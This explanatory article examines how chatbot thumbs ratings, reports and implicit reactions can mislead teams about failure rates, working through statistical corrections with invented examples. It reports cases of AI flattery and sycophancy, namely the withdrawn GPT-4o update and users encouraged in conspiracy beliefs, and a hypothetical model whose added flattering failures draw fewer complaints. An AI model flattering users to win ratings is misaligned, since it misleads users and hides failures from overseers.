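# What chatbot user feedback says about model failure

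## What the signals are and how they differ from failures

Chatbot user feedback is the record of how people react to a chatbot's answers. It consists of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, reports, typed corrections, requests for a new answer, and abandoned conversations. Makers of assisted-driving systems keep a comparable record of takeovers, in which a driver takes back control from the system. Companies that run chatbots collect feedback in bulk and often treat the negative part as a count of the model's failures. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the usual reason for trusting such a count: "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong."

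Users' reactions usually match whether the chatbot answered correctly, but not always. Suppose one user asks whether 0.999…, with the nines repeating forever, equals 1. The chatbot correctly says that it does, but the user finds this absurd and presses thumbs-down. Another user asks who wrote a half-remembered line of verse. The chatbot names the wrong poet with complete confidence, and the user types "thank you!" and closes the window. A tally of these reactions would count the correct answer as a failure and the wrong answer as a success.

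### Three groups of signals

A feedback signal is any recorded user action that someone treats as evidence about the quality of a response. Explicit signals are ratings, reactions and reports that a user gives deliberately through a button or form, such as a thumbs-down under an answer. A team can summarise thumbs ratings as a positivity rate, the share that are thumbs-ups. In-conversation feedback is a message that praises, corrects or questions a response, or repeats the request. One example, from the student chats with ChatGPT in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), is "thats still wrong". Papers also call this kind implicit or naturally occurring feedback. Behavioural signals are actions without a stated reason, such as pressing the button for a new answer, stopping the chatbot halfway or leaving.

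The groups differ enormously in volume. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) searched 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant for negative signals. They found only 65 presses of the dislike button, compared with 10,337 repeated requests, 4,773 rephrased ones and 756 "skims", in which the user sent the next message too soon to have read the answer properly. The more common signals are harder to interpret, though. Hong and colleagues point out that even sharing an answer is ambiguous, since people share answers they admire and answers they want to complain about.

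Engineers disagree about which signals to trust. *TRACE* (2026), a system that looks for dissatisfied users in conversations with AI agents, puts a thumbs-down and an abruptly ended session in the same "high confidence" class, and either one is enough to send the conversation on for diagnosis. Yet a user who leaves abruptly may have found what they wanted or been interrupted. When a team uses any of these signals to decide whether a response failed, the signal becomes a noisy label, a stand-in for the truth that is sometimes wrong. How informative the label is depends on its precision (the share of flagged responses that are failures), its recall (the share of failures that it flags), its false alarm rate (the share of sound responses that it flags) and the base rate (the share of all responses that are failures).

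### What makes a response a failure

A response is a failure if, by some stated standard, it is false, unsafe, unfit for the request or against the user's interests, regardless of what the user thinks of it. Computer engineers have long separated failures from users' reactions in much this way. In *Dependability and its Threats*, Avizienis, Laprie and Randell define a service failure as a deviation of the delivered service from correct service. This can happen because the system doesn't meet its specification or because the specification describes the system's function badly. The second cause matters a good deal for chatbots, because nobody can specify in advance what a good answer to every request would be.

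*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) treats dissatisfaction as a feeling that arises when a user perceives a response as falling short of their intent, preferences or needs. A user can therefore be dissatisfied with a good answer.

The standard for judging a response can come from several sources. Sometimes the facts are enough, as when a chatbot says that a poet wrote a particular line. But an essay can be true in every sentence and still be useless to the person who asked for it. A specification covers more cases. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy (telling users what pleases them at the cost of truth or of their interests). An expert can judge cases that no specification foresaw. Users can also judge a response later, after seeing the consequences. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied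 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Some users had thought a message Claude drafted was good enough to send to a partner or relative, but then came back with remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

These standards can disagree because each measures a different thing with different information. In April 2025 OpenAI tested an update to its GPT-4o model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the users' reaction, then withdrew it within days as sycophantic, which its own specification counts as a fault. Experts can also miss what matters to users. Hong and colleagues had three people with years of customer-service experience judge 50 responses each without seeing the users' reactions. Their verdicts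 matched the recorded feedback in 66 to 74 percent of cases, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. User error may explain some of the mismatch, but some of it must come from the experts not knowing what each user wanted. The user's later judgement may never come. Sharma and colleagues also found people who had taken up conspiracy theories with Claude's encouragement and acted on them, and most of these people continued to believe the theories.

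Adjudication, a reviewer's decision on whether a flagged response was a failure, means little unless the reviewer names the standard, because the same response can pass one standard and fail another.

### From failure to label

A failure produces a correct label only if the user notices it, minds it and acts on it, and the log then links that action to the right response. The sociologists of law Felstiner, Abel and Sarat describe a similar sequence for injuries in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (online edition 2024). People perceive a harm (naming), turn it into a grievance (blaming) and take it up as a dispute (claiming), but they may fail to do so at any stage.

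Users have trouble noticing a chatbot's failures because they ask questions they don't know the answers to. The problem predates chatbots. *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures* (2017) gives the example of a flight simulator that models flight conditions imprecisely, in a way that users cannot detect without special knowledge of the simulator. Software engineers call this a silent failure. For chatbots, the term needs a slightly broader definition, covering any failure that draws no negative signal, whether the user missed it or noticed it and did not object.

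Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to count such cases in 100,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. They used a newer language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to judge which conversations had failed and whether the user had reacted. It found some failure in 63 percent of them. In 79 percent of the failed conversations the user gave no sign of a problem, in 12 percent the user reacted, and in 9 percent the user caught some problems and missed others. The 79 percent is hard to interpret because most of the conversations contained a single user message, which left the user no later turn in which to object. Among the longer conversations, the silent share fell to 50 percent. Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the old requests. The failure rate dropped from 41.7 percent to under 10 percent, and the great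 majority of the remaining failures were again invisible. The drop is informative, but no user saw the new answers, so the lack of complaints about them was almost guaranteed.

A user may also notice a fault and not mind it much. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated true answers, false answers and, in most groups, refusals (responses that decline all or part of a request). They rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones, but were still more satisfied with the false answers than with the refusals, which scored only about 1.2 out of 5 when they came without an explanation. The researchers chose the questions, and participants might have minded the false answers more if they had a stake in them. Similarly, one participant in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) recognised that a chatbot's praise was inflated but was content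 to have it.

Others in that study did mind, but thought they could not change the model, so they either put up with it or stopped using it. Even dissatisfied users who stay in the conversation may show little sign of it. Saito and colleagues took 107 conversations in which people had marked the ChatGPT responses that dissatisfied them, and tested whether programs could pick out the messages that followed those responses. These messages made up 17.8 percent of the total, and random guessing would get the same percentage on the study's score. The best programs that read the users' messages reached about 33 percent. The sample is small, but the result suggests that much dissatisfaction barely shows in what people type next.

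A log can attach a user's feedback to the wrong response. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) assumes that each piece of feedback concerns the latest response, but acknowledges that a user may be returning to an earlier one. Button presses can be misattributed too. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of training chatbots in a live product, describes users who don't give a thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but give one to the concrete answer it made possible. Thumbs-ups are also concentrated at the end of conversations, alongside thanks and goodnights, where a user who gives one to the last message may be rating the whole conversation.

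These breaks all lose or misplace real failures, but an action that looks like a sign of failure can also occur when nothing has failed. In an example from Saito and colleagues, a user received advice on writing a search function and then sent a code fragment for displaying results. The user was not dissatisfied, but a language model that read the two messages together mistook the change of topic for a complaint. *TRACE* lists an abrupt change of topic as a sign that the user has given up. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of programmers' messages to an AI assistant, is more cautious. Its labelling guide uses the label "Cannot Judge" when a programmer pastes in a new error message without comment.

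Putting the quality of the response and the user's feeling side by side gives four combinations.

| | User pleased | User displeased |
|---|---|---|
| **Response sound** | The chatbot names the right poet and the user says thanks. | The chatbot explains correctly that 0.999… equals 1 and the user presses thumbs-down. |
| **Response failed** | The chatbot names the wrong poet and the user says thanks. | The chatbot writes code that crashes on an empty value and the user complains. |

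A count of complaints includes only the right-hand column and combines its two cells. The lower left cell also matters, because Liu and colleagues found users praising models for going along with improper requests, and Sharma and colleagues found above-average thumbs-up rates for conversations that risked distorting the user's beliefs, judgements or actions.

### What a complaint can be about

The main causes of a complaint are these:

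- A real error: the response was false, unsafe or unfit for the request, and the user caught it.
- A refusal: the chatbot declined all or part of the request. This is a failure only if it should have complied.
- Style: the user wanted bullet points, a warmer tone or fewer words. An answer that overruns a limit the user set has failed; one that is merely longer than the user likes may be sound.
- Disagreement: the user believes something else. "but my friend got a 84/100 so i think u r wrong", one of the students in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* wrote, and the friend's mark settles nothing by itself. *WildFeedback* (2024) has a related label for users who expect what the system cannot do and will not accept its limits.
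- A changed request: a user asks for a pasta recipe, gets one, and then objects that it should be vegan. The example comes from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*.
- A product fault: the answer came slowly, or the sound broke up, and the model's words had nothing to do with it.
- A slip or mischief: a thumb lands on the wrong icon, or a user gives feedback for some purpose of their own. Liu and colleagues found praise meant to coax a model into harmful tasks, and a hostile user could do the same with complaints.

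Changed and personal requests are common enough to matter. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to judge whether negative comments from real conversations contained a usable lesson for anyone asking the same question. The model classified 47.9 percent of them that way, and a human checker agreed with 86 percent of a sample of its classifications. The other comments expressed one user's wishes or offered nothing to act on. The researchers still defend feedback as a strong signal, because a model given the user's comment resolved the issue in 89 percent of cases, compared with 70 percent when it had to improve the response without the comment. This is good evidence that comments show what users want, but weaker evidence that the first response had failed, since giving a vegan recipe to a user who hadn't first asked for one would also count as resolving the issue.

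The mix of causes also varies with the product. Among 1,000 text-assistant responses with negative feedback in *UXBench*, Hong and colleagues attributed 34.3 percent to wordiness or repetition, 11.0 percent to factual error, 0.9 percent to safety or refusal problems and 0.4 percent to technical faults. They selected these cases for a benchmark, so the shares are only a rough guide to the assistant's ordinary traffic. In *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), which covers audio models, 23.0 percent of 621 complaints mentioned slow responses, 11.0 percent mentioned glitches in the sound and 23.7 percent mentioned a failure to carry out the task. Triage, which sorts flagged cases by likely cause and seriousness before full review, would therefore set aside very few complaints about the text assistant as product faults, but a large share of those about the audio models.

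## How much a noisy signal can say about failure rates

Three numbers determine how far a tally of complaints can mislead. Let b be the base rate, r the recall and a the false alarm rate. Flagged failures then make up a share br of all responses, and flagged sound responses make up a share (1 − b)a. The flag rate is the sum of the two, and precision is the part of that sum that comes from failures:

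flag rate = br + (1 − b)a

precision = br ÷ [br + (1 − b)a]

In an invented example, a chatbot gives 1,000,000 responses in a month, and 5 percent of them fail. Users flag 2 percent of the failures and 0.2 percent of the sound responses, which makes 1,000 flags on the 50,000 failures and 1,900 on the 950,000 sound responses. Precision, the share of flags that mark failures, is 34 percent, and recall, the share of failures that are flagged, is 2 percent. Users are ten times as likely to flag a failure as a sound response, but most flags are on sound responses because there are nineteen times as many of them.

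The flags are still useful for finding failures. A reviewer will find about 34 failures in 100 flagged responses, compared with 5 in 100 responses picked at random. Using the flags to count failures is harder. The flag rate can also be written as a + b(r − a), so it rises in a straight line from a as the failure rate b increases. Even a chatbot that never failed would collect 2,000 flags per million responses, and each percentage point of failures adds only 180 more.

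### How flags can move without failures, or against them

Suppose the developer changes the model and compares the next month's flags with the earlier 2,900. The table shows three things that might have happened.

| | Failures | Flags on failures | Flags on sound responses | All flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50,000 | 1,000 | 1,900 | 2,900 | 34% |
| (a) Failures halve | 25,000 | 500 | 1,950 | 2,450 | 20% |
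| (b) Failures halve, refusals become stricter | 25,000 | 500 | 2,925 | 3,425 | 15% |
| (c) Failures double, but the added ones please users | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 2,800 | 36% |

In case (a), the developer has removed half of all failures, but flags fall by only 16 percent. Flags on sound responses rise slightly because there are more sound responses to flag.

In case (b) the model also refuses more requests. The refusals are correct by the developer's standard, but users dislike them, so the false alarm rate rises from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. That one extra flag per thousand sound responses outweighs the whole improvement, and total flags rise by 18 percent. A significance test would not help. If users flag independently of one another, a rise of 525 flags is more than six times the typical chance difference between two such months, so the test would correctly confirm that the flag rate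 had gone up.

In case (c), the model has started to flatter users. They flag none of the 50,000 added failures, and because these replace sound responses that would have drawn a few flags, the total number of flags falls. Precision improves slightly, so a team that checked a sample of its flags would see nothing wrong. Only recall worsens, from 2 percent to 1 percent, and nobody can calculate recall from the flags alone.

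A change in the flag rate is therefore not enough to establish that the failure rate changed, or in which direction. A single flag rate is also consistent with very different failure rates. The original 2,900 flags could equally have come from a chatbot that fails 10 percent of the time and whose users flag 1.1 percent of the failures, or from one that fails 1 percent of the time and whose users flag about 0.27 percent of its sound responses.

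### Correcting the count

If a team knows r and a, it can work backwards from the flag rate to the base rate. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how many people have a disease from an imperfect test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen gave the standard solution in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. Writing f for the flag rate and solving f = a + b(r − a) for b gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

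b = (f − a) ÷ (r − a)

The numerator subtracts the flags that would appear even if nothing failed. The denominator is how much a failure changes the chance of a flag. In the example, (0.0029 − 0.002) ÷ (0.02 − 0.002) gives 0.05, the true base rate. Medical papers write the formula with sensitivity (r) and specificity (1 − a).

The estimator fails when r equals a. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that positive results are then equally likely with and without the disease, so their frequency carries no information about how many people have it. User flags come close to this because both rates are tiny. Dividing by their difference, 0.018, multiplies any error in the numerator by about 55. Suppose the team believes that the false alarm rate is 0.25 percent when it is really 0.2 percent, a mistake of one flag in 2,000 sound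 responses. The estimated base rate drops from 5 percent to 2.3 percent. If the team believes that the rate is 0.3 percent, the estimate is negative. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) write in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that negative estimates are common in medicine as well. They also object that the estimator treats the accuracy of the test as known when researchers have to estimate it.

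Rogan and Gladen gave a formula for the uncertainty in each case. When r and a are known exactly, the standard error of the estimate is √[f(1 − f) ÷ n] ÷ (r − a), where n is the number of responses. This is 0.3 percentage points for a million responses and 3 points for 10,000 responses, about 29 of which are flagged.

Uncertainty about r and a adds more error, and a larger log does not reduce it. Suppose the team estimates both rates by adjudicating a separate random sample of 10,000 responses. It would expect to find 500 failures, 10 of them flagged, and 9,500 sound responses, 19 of them flagged. Because both rates would be estimated from so few flags, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of about 3 points, even with a million responses in the log. The same review would have given the failure rate directly, with a standard error of 0.2 points. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence*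 (2020) notes more generally that the interval never shrinks to zero as the main sample grows, and that measuring specificity well is especially important when a disease is rare.

Edwards and colleagues illustrate the problem using a test that is much better than a thumbs-down. In an East African survey, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3 percent) tested positive for HIV. An earlier validation study had found that a rapid test common in the region detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged one of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these errors gave a prevalence of 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the validation study included only 32 uninfected people. The difference between r and a was 0.91 for the HIV test, about fifty times the difference in the chatbot example.

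The correction also assumes that the rates measured in one setting hold in the other. If the team in case (b) kept using the old false alarm rate, it would estimate that the failure rate had risen to 7.9 percent, when it had fallen to 2.5 percent. In case (c), using the old rates, it would estimate that the failure rate had fallen to 4.4 percent, when it had risen to 10 percent.

Researchers now apply this correction to language models that grade other models' answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the grader's two rates from a set of answers that humans have also graded. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that the same grader can be much better at judging one model than another, so rates measured on one model may be wrong for the next. On biology questions, the difference corresponding to r − a was 0.09 for one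 model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Using one set of rates for both models gave a confident result in favour of the less accurate one. In Fiedler's simulations, a large enough mismatch made the corrected comparison worse than the uncorrected one. A company that compares flag rates before and after a model update takes the same risk, since the update may change which failures users notice.

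If a signal never flags anything, no correction can recover the failure rate from it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared human review with the automatic quality gate of a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. The gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, while the human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. With a flag rate of zero, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is zero or negative, whatever the true failure rate. The gate reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. A language model also read the conversations, and in a set of 220 it wrote a note about a suspected bug for 125, but nobody had connected its notes to the gate.

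### Random and systematic noise

The calculations so far give every failure the same chance r of a flag and every sound response the same chance a. Machine learning researchers call this class-conditional noise, because the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. *Learning with Noisy Labels*, by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, shows how to train a classifier on such labels, with a correction that again divides by r − a. It also proves that the noise changes only the threshold at which the best classifier should call something a failure. If a response has probability p of being a failure, its chance of a flag is a + (r − a)p. When r is greater than a, the responses most likely to be failures are therefore still the most likely to be flagged. With enough data, a team could use flag rates to rank topics correctly by failure rate.

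That stops being true when recall depends on the topic. Suppose half of the million responses are about programming and half about health. Programming answers fail 3 percent of the time and health answers 7 percent, which keeps the overall rate at 5 percent. Code that crashes is easy to notice, so users flag 5 percent of the programming failures. They flag only about 0.7 percent of the health failures, because most people can't tell that a dose or a diagnosis is wrong. With a false alarm rate of 0.2 percent for both topics, users flag 1,720 programming responses and 1,180 health responses, the same total of 2,900 as before.

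Programming now looks like the weaker topic. The Rogan-Gladen correction makes the mistake worse if the team uses the overall rates, which are still exactly 2 percent and 0.2 percent. The estimated failure rates are then 8 percent for programming and 2 percent for health. A larger log would only make the team more certain of the wrong order. Trends can also mislead. If programming grew to three quarters of the traffic and the chatbot handled each topic as well as before, overall failures would fall from 5 to 4 percent while flags rose from 2,900 to 3,170 per million.

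Real labels tend to have noise of this systematic kind. *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) used a statistical test to show that the errors in a real-world dataset were unlikely to be class-conditional. Errors also depend on who gives the label, and nobody has checked the expertise of a chatbot's users. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021) models errors as more likely on difficult examples, such as blurred images, and less likely from expert raters.

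People can differ widely in how readily they report a fault, even one in plain sight. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, studied reports about street trees in New York. They estimated that residents report comparable problems at three times the rate in downtown Manhattan as in Queens, so a simple count would make Queens look better maintained than it is. Several people often report the same tree, so the researchers could use the first report to establish that a problem existed and the rate of later ones to estimate how readily people in that area report. This method is hard to apply to chatbots because usually only one person sees a given response.

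Another approach is to assume a limit on how much reporting rates differ between groups. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) considers databases in which people report harm from a system, such as an unfair loan decision or a vaccine's side effects. If no group files more than 1.25 times the average number of reports per actual harm, then a group with 1.75 times its expected share of the reports must suffer harm at least 1.4 times as often as average (1.75 ÷ 1.25). The reasoning is sound, but the limit has to come from outside the reports. In the invented example, programming draws almost twice as many flags per failure as the average, so a limit of 1.25 would be too low.

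Adjusting feedback for the mix of topics removes only part of the bias. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested this on about 10,000 model responses that GPT-4 had already scored, 62.5 percent of them as good. They simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to rate a bad response as a good one, with the ratio varying by topic. Only 26 percent of the simulated ratings were thumbs-ups, 36 points below the true share of good responses. Weighting each topic by its share of the traffic still left an error of 26 points, because dissatisfied users were also overrepresented within topics. For each topic, the team has two counts, thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, but three unknowns: the share of good responses, how often users rate good ones, and how often they rate bad ones, so many combinations fit the counts equally well.

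Morandi and Viswanathan got closer by adding assumptions about how often users rate responses and how much more often they rate bad ones. Their estimate was 55 percent, with an interval from 38 to 72 percent that included the true value. But the test was easy, because they had calibrated one of the assumptions on the simulation itself and no simulated user gave a thumbs-down to a good response or a thumbs-up to a bad one. They also define quality as whether a person would be satisfied, so even a perfect version of their method would count the flattering failures in case (c) as good responses.

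### What the absence of a flag means

The absence of a flag is weak evidence that a response was good. In the original example, 49,000 of the 997,100 unflagged responses are failures, so learning that a response drew no flag lowers the chance that it failed only from 5 percent to 4.9 percent. A team that trained a failure detector on this data, with flagged responses as failures and all the others as successes, would mislabel 98 percent of the failures as successes.

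Unflagged responses are better described as unlabelled. Machine-learning researchers call the general problem positive-unlabelled learning, where "positive" means whatever the label marks, here a failure. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) gives the example of a database of proteins involved in carrying signals across cell membranes. Nobody had compiled a list of proteins that didn't belong in the database. When the researchers checked 4,906 records from outside it by hand, they found 348 that did belong.

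Elkan and Noto's solution needs the labelled cases to be a random sample of all the positive cases, an assumption called "selected completely at random". If it holds, a case's chance of being labelled equals its chance of being positive multiplied by a constant c, which is the recall. A classifier trained to predict the label will then rank cases correctly, and dividing its output by c gives the probability that a case is positive. To estimate c, they average the classifier's output over labelled cases held out of training. These cases are all positive, so their chance of having been labelled should be c. In an artificial example where c was 0.2, the method gave 0.193. The overall share of positives is the share of labelled cases divided by c.

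User flags meet neither of the conditions this method requires. Elkan and Noto assume that every labelled case is truly positive, but about two thirds of the flags in the invented example are on sound responses. Dividing the flag rate of 0.29 percent by the recall of 2 percent therefore gives a base rate of 14.5 percent, nearly three times the true figure. Reviewing the flags first would remove the false alarms and leave 1,000 confirmed failures. Dividing that count by the recall gives the correct total number of failures.

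The team would still have to know the recall, and Elkan and Noto's method for estimating it assumes random selection. Most methods make that assumption, according to the survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018). But Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, point out that most positive and unlabeled data is biased, for example because people label the more obvious positives. A chatbot's confirmed failures would be biased in the same way. In the two-topic example, three quarters of them concern programming, although health answers account for 70 percent of all failures. A detector trained on them would learn mainly to find programming failures.

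## Thumbs ratings and report buttons

A thumbs-down shows that a user disliked an answer, but not why. The companies behind the main chatbots therefore show a short form after the user clicks, and most also collect the conversation around the answer. How much a reviewer can learn from a rating depends on what the user enters in the form and how much of this data the company keeps.

### What happens after the press

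In ChatGPT, a user who presses thumbs-down can tap "Select an issue" and choose from a list. OpenAI directs people to one of the options, "Safety or Legal concern", to report a message that may break its terms or the law. Claude's thumbs-down opens a form with a drop-down list of issue types and a field for saying what was unsatisfying, according to a third-party tutorial, Guideflow's *How to give negative feedback on a response in Claude.ai*. Google's Gemini has "Good response" and "Bad response" buttons. Users can then select a reason, such as "Offensive / Unsafe", and add a comment, though both steps are optional, according to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, opens a pane where users can say what went wrong.

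The button sits under a single response, but the feedback record usually includes more than that response. The rules for what is recorded are in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and the help pages of Google and Microsoft.

| | What the company collects with a rating | What it does with the record |
|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT** | The entire conversation | May train models on it, even if the user has opted out of training |
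| **Claude** | The entire conversation | Stores it for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using it |
| **Gemini** | The associated conversation, including uploaded files and data from connected apps | Has trained staff review it and keeps it for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account |
| **Microsoft 365 Copilot** | The thumb at once; the prompt and response only if the user presses Submit; the chat history only if the user also agrees to send it | Uses it to improve Copilot |

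Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* allows Google to collect more than the conversation a user gives feedback on. If the user has turned off the setting that saves their activity, the feedback can include their chats from the last 24 hours.

The surrounding conversation helps a reviewer work out which response was at fault. Some Copilot ratings lack this context. If a user presses thumbs-down and closes the pane, Microsoft receives only the rating, so it can count the rating but nobody can judge whether it was justified.

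These rules may also discourage people from rating. Someone who has asked about a medical problem may not want to share the whole conversation to give a thumbs-down. An IT administrator can read employees' Copilot feedback with their names attached, or turn off the thumbs buttons. In the Playground, OpenAI's testing page for developers, the thumbs-down button appears only if the account owner has enabled it. If a large customer sends no complaints, its staff may be satisfied, or they may not have the button.

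The feedback form also limits what people can say. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes how ChatGPT's feedback features narrowed over time. When OpenAI launched the chatbot in late 2022, it invited free-form reports of risks and harms through an online form and ran a competition with prizes of $500 in credits. By May 2023, clicking a thumb opened a text box with a few checkboxes, and by May 2024 a list of categories had replaced the text box as the first thing users saw. Categories make complaints easier to count, but a user whose complaint fits none of them has to pick the nearest one or give up.

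Cooper and Zafiroglu also point out that users could give feedback only individually, with no way to discuss a problem or submit a complaint together, and couldn't change a rating after submitting it. The second restriction matters for failures that take time to show. Some of the Claude users studied by Sharma and colleagues sent messages that the chatbot had drafted and later regretted it. If ratings can't be changed, a person in that position can't take back a thumbs-up.

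Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 to find out what they used the features for. The 152 who had written comments most often did so to contribute to the development of AI. Their next most common reasons were to describe their own use of the product, report technical faults and suggest new features. Raising social or ethical concerns came last. Cooper and Zafiroglu conclude that the design steers users towards the chatbot's performance. The survey can't establish that, because all the respondents used the same interface and might have cared most about performance whatever the design. Either way, a low number of complaints about bias is poor evidence that the answers are unbiased.

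### Who gives ratings

Most responses never receive a rating. Hong and colleagues found 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions, or about one in 600, and Meta has found that only about 0.1 percent of messages get a "Love" reaction. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, by contrast, 76 percent of respondents had given a thumbs rating, and just over half of those said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. But the researchers recruited in forums for AI enthusiasts and screened paid participants with a question about whether they gave feedback. Respondents may also have overestimated how often they pressed the button. The survey is therefore more useful for describing people who rate than for estimating how many do.

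More than three quarters of the respondents were between 18 and 34, 63 percent were men, and 41 percent had used AI or data science tools more than casually before ChatGPT. Daily users were more likely than others to give thumbs ratings, and people who had used earlier AI tools were more likely to write comments. Both associations were weak, at 0.17 and 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the 78 respondents who had used none of the feedback features, 35 percent had not known about them.

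Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a question differ from people who don't. It can affect chatbot ratings in two ways. First, the same person may be more willing to rate a bad experience than a good one, as Morandi and Viswanathan assumed in their simulation. Second, some kinds of people rate more often than others, whatever they think of the answer.

The second kind of bias can make an improving model look worse. In an invented example, experts send 200,000 of a chatbot's million monthly requests and casual users send the other 800,000. Experts are satisfied with 80 percent of the answers and rate one in 100. Casual users are satisfied with 95 percent and rate one in 500. Within each group, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally willing to rate. Users are satisfied with 92 percent of all answers, but the positivity rate is 87 percent because experts supply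 more than half of the ratings.

The company then releases a better model. Satisfaction rises to 83 percent among experts and 96 percent among casual users. Casual users have also grown used to good answers and now rate only one answer in 2,000. Overall satisfaction has risen to 93.4 percent, but the positivity rate has fallen to 85 percent because experts now supply five sixths of the ratings.

The mix of thumbs-downs could shift in a similar way. A better model makes fewer blunders that anyone can spot, so a larger share of its remaining failures are ones that only a knowledgeable user would notice. Changes in the user base can also shift the mix. Cooper and Zafiroglu cite surveys in which about 15 percent of American adults had used ChatGPT in spring 2023 and 23 percent by March 2024, and they note that early adopters tend to be better educated and more interested in new technology than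 later users.

A company can avoid part of this problem by comparing two models at the same time. Before a release, OpenAI runs A/B tests, in which it gives a new model to a small number of users and compares thumbs ratings and other measures. If the company assigns users to the models at random, both groups begin with a similar mix of people. The people who leave ratings may still differ between the groups, because a new model can irritate or delight users who would not otherwise have rated anything.

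A team could also weight the ratings. In the invented example, if the team knew which ratings came from experts, it could weight the two groups by their share of the traffic and recover the true 93.4 percent. With real users, some error would probably remain, as it did when Morandi and Viswanathan weighted ratings by topic. Weighting also requires information about the rater. Anthropic removes the user's ID before it uses feedback and does not combine the feedback with the person's other conversations. This protects privacy but makes it hard to tell whether a rating came from a daily user or a newcomer, or whether ten complaints came from one person or ten.

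### What a report means

A report, unlike a thumbs-down, is supposed to alert the company specifically to content that is dangerous, illegal or against its rules. Google's office programs separate the two, with a "Report" option for spam, fraud and illegal content and a "Bad suggestion" button for general dissatisfaction. ChatGPT users reach the safety category through the thumbs-down, so a raw count of thumbs-downs mixes reports of dangerous answers with complaints about dull ones. Perplexity, an AI search engine, has a flag icon under its answers, which Gomez, in *How can I report incorrect or inaccurate answers?*, invites users to click for repetition, ignored instructions and outdated information. On other services, a flag often signals abuse. Comparing two companies' flag counts would therefore reveal little about which chatbot is safer.

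People also report content they merely dislike. Google warns users of its notebook product that content they disagree with "is not always a violation" of its policies. A user may sincerely consider an answer harmful because it contradicts their political views, and report it under the safety category. Another may choose the safety category because it seems likely to get a faster response than "unhelpful". Neither report shows that the answer was unsafe, so the selected category is best treated as a claim for a reviewer to check.

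Reports can come from people who took no part in the conversation. ChatGPT users can publish a conversation as a link, and anyone who opens the link can report the conversation without signing in, as OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* explains. This is sensible, because the person with the most reason to object may be someone the conversation defames. But it also lets a group report one conversation many times, in protest or to get it removed. A group could target private conversations too, if its members all asked the chatbot about the same politician and all reported the answers.

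The totals alone don't show whether reports came from a coordinated campaign or from many people who found a fault independently. The text and timing of the reports help somewhat, since campaigners may copy one another's wording and act within a few hours. But people who run into the same serious fault on the same day also write similar reports at similar times.

A company could instead give more weight to users whose earlier reports were upheld by reviewers. That would reduce the influence of pranksters and habitual complainers, but the company would need a lasting record of who reported what, which it can't keep if reports are anonymous or feedback is de-linked. This weighting could also penalise honest users who notice unusual problems, if reviewers wrongly rejected their first reports.

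Having reviewers judge each reported response avoids most of these difficulties because the decision depends on the response, not on how many people object to it. Reviewers should act on one accurate report of instructions for making a poison even if nobody else complains, while a correct answer about an election remains correct even if a thousand people report it. Campaigns can still delay reviewers from reaching accurate reports by filling the queue.

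### Complaints that tests did not confirm

In August and early September 2025, Claude users complained that its answers had got worse. Developers posted examples of broken code and contradictory answers on Reddit, X and YouTube, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Some suspected that Anthropic was deliberately throttling the model or had secretly replaced it. On September 17, Anthropic published *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), which confirmed the drop in quality but attributed it to three bugs in the systems that run Claude.

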